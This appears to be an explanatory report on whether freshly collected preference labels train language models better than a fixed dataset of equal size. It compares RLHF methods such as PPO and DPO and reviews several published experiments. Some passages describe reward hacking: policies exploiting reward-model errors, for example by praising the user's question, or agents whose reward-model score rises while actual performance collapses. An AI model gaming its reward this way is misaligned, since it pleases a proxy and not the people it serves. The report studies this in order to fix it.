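# When newly collected preference labels beat a fixed dataset of the same size

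## What online and offline preference data are, and how to count the labels

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments of which of two responses to the same request is better. It comes late in development, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference data is usually called offline if developers collect all the judgments before this training starts, which gives them a fixed dataset, and online if they keep collecting judgments during training, on responses the model currently writes.

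Judgments cost money, especially when people make them, so developers want to know whether online or offline data gives a better model for the same number of judgments. Most published comparisons favor online methods, but researchers disagree about why. New judgments may carry more information, the model may benefit from training on its own responses, whoever scores them, or the online runs may have used extra judgments that nobody counted. Some researchers doubt that online methods gain much over a good fixed dataset.

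### From judgments to a reward model

In this report, the starting model is the model that has been trained to imitate example answers. Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and it generates text by drawing from that distribution.

Developers usually draw two responses to a prompt from the starting model and show both to a labeler, who picks the better one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). That pick is a preference label. The dataset holds the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

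A reward model converts many such picks into a scoring rule. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry formula links these scores to the labeler's choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

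The formula allows for disagreement between labelers, which does occur in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trained labelers hired for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of new responses without another label. However, its scores may be unreliable for responses unlike those the labelers saw, since it was trained only on their labels.

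### How PPO and DPO use the labels

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities toward responses that score well, over and over. The quantity it maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

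Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The last term is a penalty weighted by $\beta$.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the trained policy, and it equals zero when the two models are identical. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) held it at 10 when they trained a model to write cheerful continuations of stories. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) more likely under the trained policy than under the starting model. Without a penalty,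 the policy would move toward responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the PPO objective has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the log-ratios can go straight into the reward model's own loss:

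$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is an average over the labeled dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $h(y)$ is the log-ratio for a response $y$. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the starting model. The correction is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

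*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO and DPO would arrive at the same policy if the optimization were free of error. In practice they differ because PPO averages over responses that the current policy writes, while DPO, in its ordinary form, averages over responses that some model wrote before training began (see the subscripts in the two formulas).

### Two choices under one name

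The word "online" covers two separate decisions a developer makes. One is whether to train the policy on its own current responses, called on-policy samples, and the other is whether to keep buying labels during training. In this report, labels are fixed if the developer bought them all before training, and fresh if the developer bought them during training, on responses from the current or a recent policy.

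Researchers have used the terms in opposite ways. Ziegler and colleagues called a run offline when labelers judged only the original model's responses, even though PPO then trained the policy on two million of its own samples. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call a similar arrangement online. Their online algorithm trains on the policy's own samples, but the preference model that ranks those samples is trained on the same labeled pairs that their offline algorithm uses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) follows the older usage and classes most existing RLHF as offline, because developers collect the labels once and train the reward model on that fixed set.

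Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, come closer to separating the two decisions. Their comparison of methods has one column for on-policy generation and another for online feedback. But they count a reward model's scores as online feedback, so a method that never buys another label can still get a tick in both columns. (They do add that such a reward model, fitted to older responses, may misjudge newer ones.)

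Sorting by where the responses and the labels come from avoids the trouble:

| Arrangement | Responses the policy trains on | Preference labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Fixed before training | Fixed | Rafailov and colleagues' standard pipeline |
| PPO with one reward model | On-policy samples, scored by the reward model | Fixed | The "offline" runs of Ziegler and colleagues |
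| Repeated rounds | On-policy samples | Fresh | The "online" runs of Ziegler and colleagues |

Comparing ordinary DPO with PPO on the same labels tests the combined effect of on-policy samples and a separate reward model. The value of fresh labels can be tested by comparing PPO on a single frozen reward model with repeated rounds of labeling. An experiment that compares ordinary DPO with repeated rounds adds both on-policy samples and fresh labels, so its result can't show which change caused any difference.

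Some methods generate new responses in repeated rounds without collecting new judgments from labelers. Dong and colleagues ran three iterations of what they call online iterative RLHF, each with 20,000 new prompts and a batch of new responses from the current policy. A reward model trained on public preference datasets picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. No labeler judged the new responses, so these runs belong in the same category as PPO on one reward model.

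Genuine rounds vary in size. In the formal protocol of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), each round uses one prompt. The current policy writes two responses, the pair is labeled and added to the dataset, and the policy is updated. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat collection and training indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from supervised models rather than PPO policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules. The offline schedule collects all its data from the starting model. The periodic schedule retrains after every 400 batches of 64 labels, so each round has 25,600 labels. The online schedule updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.

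Ziegler and colleagues chose something in between, fitting the reward model once before PPO began and refitting it 19 times during training. They also collected labels faster early on, with three quarters of the labels not collected at the start scheduled for the first half of PPO training. Afterwards they recommended larger, slower batches, partly because labeling quality was hard to control at that speed.

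### What counts as one label

The number of labels in a preference dataset depends on what counts as one label. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses and asked for the best one, so each label records a preference for one response over three others. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Their reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, so it held about 33,000 labels if each ranking counts as one, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million if each pairwise comparison does.

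Both counts are valid, but the 36 comparisons from one ranking are far less informative than 36 separate judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. Counting each ranking or choice as one label is closer to what the developer pays for, though ranking nine responses takes longer than choosing between two.

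Some labels in a total add no new questions. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each to measure agreement, and they included the repeats in their totals. If that share held throughout, 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 distinct questions. They also counted the labels they collected to track progress, and used them to train the reward model.

Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, exclude from their label totals the comparisons they use to choose a checkpoint in offline runs. They save a checkpoint every 160 batches and keep the one that does best on 1,000 test prompts, as judged by the same simulator that supplies the training labels. A run of 200,000 labels produces about 20 checkpoints, so choosing among them takes about 20,000 more comparisons. With human labelers, these would add to the cost of the run.

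When labelers are simulated, a model's verdict should count as a label if it adds information that the labels already collected do not contain, and not otherwise. Asghari and colleagues simulate people with a large reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The model in training gets information about that simulator only through the simulator's choices, so each choice counts as a label. They also fit a smaller reward model to those choices. Its scores do not count as labels, because all its information about the simulator's preferences comes from choices already counted.

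### Three meanings of an equal budget

Two runs can have the same budget of labels, KL divergence or compute, but runs that match on one can still differ on the others.

Comparing methods at equal numbers of labels suits a developer who pays for judgments. The result can be summarized as a label efficiency ratio, which is the number of fixed labels needed to reach some level of performance divided by the number of fresh labels needed to reach the same level. If 60,000 fixed labels match 20,000 fresh ones, the ratio is 3. Asghari and colleagues plot performance against labels in this way. However, their online algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt and sends only two of them to the labeler, then also trains on further pairs that the reward model selects. For another 64 prompts, it samples 16 responses to each and trains on pairs the reward model selects, without buying any labels. The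 algorithm therefore samples 32 responses for every label, against about four in their offline runs. The comparison is fair if only labels matter, since the extra samples need no labeler, but it would mislead a developer whose scarce resource is computing.

Tang and colleagues instead compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They find that, for both kinds of algorithm, performance first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from that model, because each algorithm optimizes an imperfect proxy for what the labeler wants. A single comparison at the end of training could therefore catch one method near its peak and the other well past it. Plotting performance against KL divergence shows the whole curve and puts very different algorithms and settings on one scale. But KL divergence doesn't measure labeling cost, since two policies can be the same distance from the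 starting model even if one has used ten times as many labels as the other. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both sides the same labeled pairs, so their main comparison doesn't measure the value of fresh labels.

An equal-label comparison has the opposite weakness. If the fixed-label run used a heavy penalty and the fresh-label run a light one, the policies end up at different distances from the starting model, and some of the gap in quality may come from the difference in penalties.

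Of the conditions for a fair comparison, experimenters most readily drop equal compute. Tang and colleagues say they do not treat it as a main factor, while noting that online algorithms use more compute because of the sampling and the extra reward model. Collecting labels in rounds adds to this. In the periodic schedule of Asghari and colleagues, every round restarts from the initial models and trains on all the labels so far, so total compute grows as the rounds get shorter. Dong and colleagues instead continued each iteration from the previous policy, which halved their training time without any loss in performance that they noticed.

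### Counting 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer collects 20,000 preference labels all at once. The starting model writes two responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and labelers choose the one they prefer in each pair. DPO trains only on those pairs. With PPO, a reward model fitted to the same choices might score two million new responses, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, but the label count is still 20,000.

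Suppose the developer instead buys the 20,000 labels in four rounds of 5,000. The first round has to use responses from the starting model, because no trained policy exists yet, so those 5,000 labels are the same kind as before. Any advantage of fresh labels has to come from the other 15,000, which are for responses from a trained policy. The last 5,000 are for responses from the policy trained in the third round, so the final model's own responses go unlabeled unless the developer pays for an evaluation. If each round retrains from scratch on all the labels collected so far, the training passes cover 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 labels. The total of 50,000 is two and a half times the work of a single pass over the full set, for the same spending on labels.

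The last run queries an AI judge, a language model prompted to choose between two responses, at every training step. *BPO* (2024) describes this as potentially infeasible with human annotators. Guo and colleagues did it with a large model as the judge and 128 pairs per step. They report that the policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, by which point the judge had labeled about 256,000 pairs. They queried it on each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first response, which took about 512,000 queries. Counting each pair as one label, the run had by then used nearly 13 times the developer's budget.

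If limited to 20,000 labels, the same run would stop in its 157th step. Guo and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps, so the labels would run out almost as soon as it reached its full value. A fair test with equal numbers of labels would require either redesigning the run for 20,000 labels or giving the fixed dataset 256,000 labels from the same judge.

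## The case that fresh labels are worth more

Developers who pay for fresh labels are mostly trying to keep the reward model accurate. A reward model is trained only on responses that labelers have seen, and PPO then changes the kind of response the policy produces. On this view, a label on a current response can correct an error that began to matter only during training, which another label on an old response probably can't do.

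### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose the starting model opens one response in 1,000 by praising the user's question, and labelers slightly dislike this. The developer buys 20,000 labels on pairs of responses from that model. About 40 of the pairs contain one response with praise and one without, and only those labels give direct evidence of whether labelers like praise. If the responses with praise happened to be more thorough in most of those pairs, the fitted reward model may give praise a small positive score.

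The reward model's error of overrating praise hardly matters for the starting model, which praises the question in one response in 1,000. But PPO raises the probability of whatever scores well, and praise is easy to produce, so the policy may soon praise the question in half its responses. The scores rise while the labelers' opinion of the policy falls, and nothing in the fixed dataset reveals the problem. PPO is also more likely than chance to run into such errors, because it moves the policy toward responses that score too high.

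Now the developer buys another 5,000 labels. About 10 of them will compare a response with praise to one without if the pairs come from the starting model, and about 2,500 will if the pairs come from the current policy. A fresh label is therefore about 250 times as likely to be informative about this error.

Fresh labels lose this advantage if the developer waits too long to collect them. Once 999 responses in 1,000 contain praise, only about 10 of 5,000 fresh pairs compare a response with praise to one without, the same number as before training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that reward model errors can accumulate, and that they are hard to correct with feedback once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. Fresh labels also do little to correct the opposite error, in which the reward model scores a good kind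 of response too low, because the policy stops writing such responses and labelers never see them.

More fixed labels would help with part of this. With 200,000 labels instead of 20,000, the developer would have about 400 informative pairs, and an accident in the sample would be less likely. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe another part that no number of fixed labels removes. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs that policy $\pi$ generates. Let $\pi^1$ be the starting model and $\pi^i$ the policy at a later step. Then

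$$\theta^{\circ}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta),\qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^{\circ})\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^{*})$$

With unlimited labels on the starting model's responses, training arrives at $\theta^{\circ}$. But the developer needs $\theta^{*}$, which fits the labeler's preferences best on the responses the policy writes now. By definition, $\theta^{\circ}$ can't fit the preferences on those responses better than $\theta^{*}$ does, and the gap between them doesn't shrink as the fixed dataset grows. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

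The result assumes that the reward model can't represent the labeler's preferences exactly. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and fitting it to the starting model's responses puts those errors on responses the starting model rarely produces. If the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, $\theta^{\circ}$ would do as well as $\theta^{*}$, and the only remaining problem would be the shortage of examples. So this part of the argument should weaken as reward models improve, although nobody expects them to be perfect.

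Researchers have seen the drift in practice. In an Atari experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a new agent learned from scratch using a frozen reward model from an earlier run. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar pattern with human judges. Optimizing against the reward model improved summaries at first, then made them worse, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

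These results establish the problem but don't show that fresh labels are the best solution. A developer can also keep the policy near the responses that labelers judged by using a heavier KL penalty or stopping training earlier. Fresh labels should therefore be worth most when the policy has to move far from those responses to become good.

### Early labels and later labels in games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the oldest direct test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They trained the policy and the reward model at the same time and sent new clips to the labeler throughout. In one variant, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training.

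The variant did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up endlessly repeating volleys. The early clips came from an untrained player, which presumably loses many points and wins very few. A reward model trained on labels for such clips would learn that losing a point is bad, but not much about winning one. Christiano and colleagues describe the general problem similarly, saying that the reward model captured only part of the true reward and that maximizing that part produced bizarre behavior.

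Both versions trained the policy on its own behavior, scored by a reward model, so the difference comes from when the labels were collected. Each curve averages five runs for the robots and three for Atari, more than in any of the later studies with human labelers. But the labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The label budgets also differed slightly on Atari, apparently 5,000 for the early-label runs and 5,500 for the others, though that gap is probably too small to explain the result.

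A bigger reason for caution is that the first clips showed an agent acting at random, whereas preference training for a language model usually begins with a model that already writes passable answers. The policy in a game also determines which situations it will face next, so its early clips may not include situations that a better player would reach. In summarization, the articles stay the same and only the summaries change. The game results therefore probably overstate what a language model developer would lose by labeling everything at the start.

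### Sixty thousand labels on summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models with human labelers, and they gave drift as their reason for collecting labels during training. After the initial fit, they refit the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new random last layer and making one pass through all the labels so far. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept only the latest 3,000 labels in their Atari runs, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels more often early in training and spaced the refits evenly by number of labels, so the refits were also more frequent early on. The reward model therefore went longer between corrections toward the end, when the policy was probably furthest from the starting model.

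The summarization experiments used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The fresh-label and fixed-label models had 60,000 labels each, and both were trained with PPO, so both learned from on-policy samples. According to the paper's introduction, labelers preferred the fresh-label policy 71% of the time on TL;DR. The results table gives 64% for TL;DR, without explaining the difference, and 65% for the news articles. The table is the safer source because it comes with a description of the procedure, in which each model summarized 1,024 articles and three labelers voted on each pair of summaries.

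The same table has comparisons between fresh-label models with different budgets, which help in judging the result:

| Opponent of the model with 60,000 fresh labels | Articles it won, TL;DR | Articles it won, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 fixed labels | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 fresh labels | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 fresh labels | 79% | 47% |

With 1,024 articles, the standard error on a figure like 64% is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of articles can't account for the gap. Variation between training runs might explain some of it. On TL;DR, the model with 60,000 fresh labels lost 40–60 to the one with 30,000, and the extra labels seem unlikely to have done harm. If chance in training can produce that loss, it could also produce a good part of a 64–36 win. The fresh-label model won by similar margins on both datasets, which makes pure chance less likely, but two pairs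 of runs are still very few.

Automatic scores are no stronger as evidence. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. On the news articles, the fresh-label model averaged 28.7 and the fixed-label model 25.6, a gap that Ziegler and colleagues say could be "largely noise". On TL;DR, the scores were 11.2 and 11.1. The fresh-label model with only 15,000 labels scored 29.6 on the news articles, higher than both of those models. Taken literally, that score would put the label efficiency ratio above 4, but it would also mean that another 45,000 fresh labels made the model worse.

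The penalty adds some uncertainty too. Ziegler and colleagues kept its weight fixed for summarization, but they note that runs with the same weight sometimes end at quite different KL divergences. They don't give the final divergences of the two summarization policies, so one may have ended with a higher divergence than the other.

It is also unclear what the winning model was better at. The model with 60,000 fresh labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on the news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The same pool of labelers supplied the training labels and judged the final models, so the 64% could partly reflect a closer fit to that habit. But copying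 did keep the summaries truthful, while the fixed-label model's summaries were often inaccurate.

Labeling conditions may have put the fresh labels at a disadvantage. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, checked their work by mixing benchmark questions with real ones. The benchmarks used the original model's responses, so workers could in principle tell them apart from the real questions once the policy had changed. Ziegler and colleagues had quality problems in the online runs. If those problems made the fresh labels noisier, fresh labels of the same quality as the fixed dataset's might have shown a larger advantage.

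On two simpler tasks, fresh labels made no visible difference. Labelers judged continuations of book excerpts, choosing the most cheerful in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. With 5,000 labels each, the fresh-label policy tied the fixed-label policy 50–50 on cheerfulness and won 52–48 on descriptiveness. These results are weak evidence against the drift argument, because more labels of any kind would hardly have helped. A policy with 20,000 fixed labels beat the one with 5,000 by only 52–48 on cheerfulness and 53–47 on descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models need very few examples to recognize sentiment, in which case the reward model had already learned most of what it could use from 5,000 labels.

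### An equal-sized dataset from better models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two responses at each turn. Ziegler and colleagues' model had 774 million parameters.

The helpfulness labels came in three batches:

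- The base data has about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model, which Anthropic had trained to imitate its own behavior under a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- The rejection-sampling data has about 52,000. Here the starting model usually wrote 16 candidates, and a reward model trained on the base data picked the best one to show.
- The online data has about 22,000, on responses from a series of RLHF policies that Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

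Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on all three batches to one trained without the online data. But the preferred policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, so they ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an even mix of about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data at various points during training. The paper shows this in a plot of Elo scores, a chess rating system, but doesn't state the margin in the text.

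As in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, both policies trained on their own samples, so on-policy training can't explain the gap. The gap has to come from the data, but the data differed in several ways, only one of which was the age of the labels.

A third of the mix came from rejection sampling, which filters the starting model's own responses for quality. Only the online third contained comparisons of responses from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't test base data with only online data or only rejection-sampling data added, so it can't separate drift from the benefit of comparing better responses. Bai and colleagues see the two as closely linked. They argue that reward models become unreliable at high scores because the data contain few responses that good, and that newer policies supply them.

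The prompts differed as well. Bai and colleagues explain in a footnote that they trained each policy on prompts from its own comparison dataset, plus model-generated ones. In the mixed arm, many of the prompts came from conversations with stronger models, so some of the gain may come from training on conversations more like those in the final test. Bai and colleagues had evidence that this kind of shift matters. Their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the later policies, and a significant part of the error disappeared when they scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead of held-out prompts.

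The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved. Better workers would have made the later labels more accurate, whatever responses they judged. But choosing between two good responses is harder, which would have made those labels somewhat less accurate. On held-out comparisons, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers 74% of the time for the base data, 70% for the rejection-sampling data and 67% for the online data.

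A more serious problem for a developer with a fixed budget is that the mixed dataset, though the same size as the other, depended on labels outside it. The rejection-sampling responses came from a system that had already used all 44,000 base labels, and the policies behind the online responses had learned from a growing pool that reached 118,000 helpfulness labels in total. A developer with only 44,000 labels couldn't have produced the same mix, because they would have had to generate the later responses with weaker reward models and policies. The experiment supports the claim that labels on better, more recent responses are more useful for training, but it doesn't measure how much the whole online process improves a model per label bought.

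The counts also leave out some labels that Anthropic paid for, because Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. As the responses improved and became harder to tell apart, these near-ties probably became more common, which would raise the price of each usable fresh label.

### How far the human evidence goes

The results with human labelers are consistent with the drift argument. Fresh labels won on both summarization datasets and in the dialogue experiment, and they tied on tasks where extra labels had stopped helping. But outside the style tasks, the evidence comes from only three pairs of policies, apparently with one training run per policy and no error bars that cover variation between runs. Ziegler and colleagues explain that repeating a run with human labelers is expensive.

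The models are also old. Bai and colleagues split the fixed data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The scores eventually diverged in every case, but Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust. If robustness keeps improving with size, a present-day reward model might need less correction over the same amount of training.

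Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with human labelers in 2025 or 2026. Asghari and colleagues published results for equal numbers of labels in 2026, but they used a simulated labeler.

### Correcting drift with the old labels

Some researchers accept that drift is a serious problem but try to correct it without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the fixed dataset at intervals, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight for a pair is

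$$w=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\;\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\;\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two responses, the pair gets nine times the weight. This weighting directs the reward model's limited capacity toward responses the current policy is likely to write, and with enough data it recovers $\theta^{*}$. Ackermann and colleagues report that it produced better final policies than standard PPO or DPO did on a summarization task and a chatbot task, with no additional labels or samples.

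*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest, unlabeled responses after each PPO epoch. In a test of whether a model complies with or refuses requests appropriately, the policy improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model.

In the praise example, reweighting would multiply the influence of the 40 informative pairs, which helps if the reward model had neglected them but amplifies the error if those pairs happened to be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues' guarantee reflects this risk, because its bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. At a KL divergence of 10, the probability ratio for a typical response is about 22,000, so a pair of typical responses would need a weight of nearly 500 million. A fixed dataset of ordinary size is unlikely to contain even one such pair. Reweighting may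 therefore replace some fresh labels early in training, but it has fewer relevant pairs to draw on as the policy moves away from the responses that labelers judged.

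## The case that training on the model's own samples matters more than new labels

In the experiments with human labelers, every language model policy trained on its own samples, whether its labels were fixed or fresh, so those experiments can't show how much on-policy samples help on their own. Some researchers think they help a lot. In their view, a developer with a fixed set of labels should fit a reward model to them and train the policy on its own responses, scored by that model. They expect this policy to outperform one trained with DPO directly on the same labeled pairs, without any new labels.

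Testing whether the model's own samples matter more than new labels requires a reward model that stays frozen throughout training. Runs that query a judge at every step can't separate the two effects, because they add new labels along with the new samples.

### What a labeled pair leaves open

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses in each labeled pair. When training lowers the probability of the rejected response, other responses must become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

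Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example. Suppose only three responses exist. The starting model writes A half the time, B half the time, and C never. The dataset holds one label, which prefers A to B. If the trained policy writes A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

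The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that always writes A therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO can't end up at the second policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response the starting model never writes.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. But Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a toy task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that no label covered from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because the penalty applies to every response the policy generates.

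This suggests why a policy's own samples might help. If the policy starts to favor C, C appears in its samples, and both the reward model and the penalty can act on it at the next step, whereas fixed pairs would never show the change.

### One set of labels, two ways to train

Tang and colleagues tested the view in detail on four public datasets of paired responses: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. They replaced the human labelers with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the original choices. This model, which they call the golden preference model, relabeled every training pair.

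The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online arm first fitted a preference model of the same size to the pairs and froze it. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one wins, whereas a reward model scores each separately. At every step, the policy wrote two responses to each of 32 prompts, and the frozen model picked the winners. A standard run of 4,000 steps produced 128,000 new pairs, none of which the golden model labeled.

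Both arms minimized the same loss, IPO (identity preference optimization), a close relative of DPO. In the notation used above for DPO, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

This loss is lowest when the gap between winner and loser equals $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At the usual setting of $\beta=0.1$ that gap is 5, so the target odds of the winner over the loser are about 150 times ($e^5$) their value under the starting model.

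The golden model measured quality by comparing each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rates were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The prompts came from the training data, so the results don't show how well either method works on new prompts.

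The frozen preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labeled responses, so training on a policy's own samples doesn't prevent drift.

The follow-up experiments are more informative, because they separate the effect of on-policy samples from that of the preference model.

### The same pairs in a different order

The online arm might have won only because it trained on more varied responses. To check, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels, and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, apart from small numerical differences, so they shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them.

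The new policy was trained on the same responses and preference labels as the online policy, but overall it did little better than policies trained on the original pairs.

The extra labels can't explain the online arm's lead, because the shuffled run had all 128,000 of them, and the variety of responses can't explain it either. But the shuffled run's pairs weren't matched to the policy at each step. At step 100, an online run trains the policy on responses it has just written, while a shuffled run may use a pair from step 3,900, with two responses that the policy might almost never write.

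A policy can evidently learn from slightly old samples. Tang and colleagues also tried lighter shuffling, and performance held steady for a while before it dropped. Developers can therefore reduce costs by generating responses in large batches.

### New labels on a stronger policy's responses

The original responses may have been too poor to learn from. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, to write two new responses to each prompt. The golden model labeled these pairs, and the starting model then trained on them for 20,000 steps at several learning rates.

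The policy trained on this data improved only slightly, and its win rate stayed far below that of the policy that wrote the data. A developer who did this would have paid for new labels on excellent responses and gained almost nothing. In theory, minimizing the IPO loss should produce a policy better than the one that wrote the data, but the proof assumes that the data could contain any possible response. A trained policy's samples cover only a small part of that range.

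Two further datasets, also with new golden labels, helped explain the failure. In the first, each pair contained a response from the online policy at step 800 and one from step 4,000. These pairs differed clearly in quality, but they didn't help either. In the second, each pair contained a response from the starting model and one from step 800, and this dataset worked about as well as the original data. Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one response in each pair should come from the starting model. Such pairs are close to on-policy when training begins, so they allow at least one solid step of improvement.

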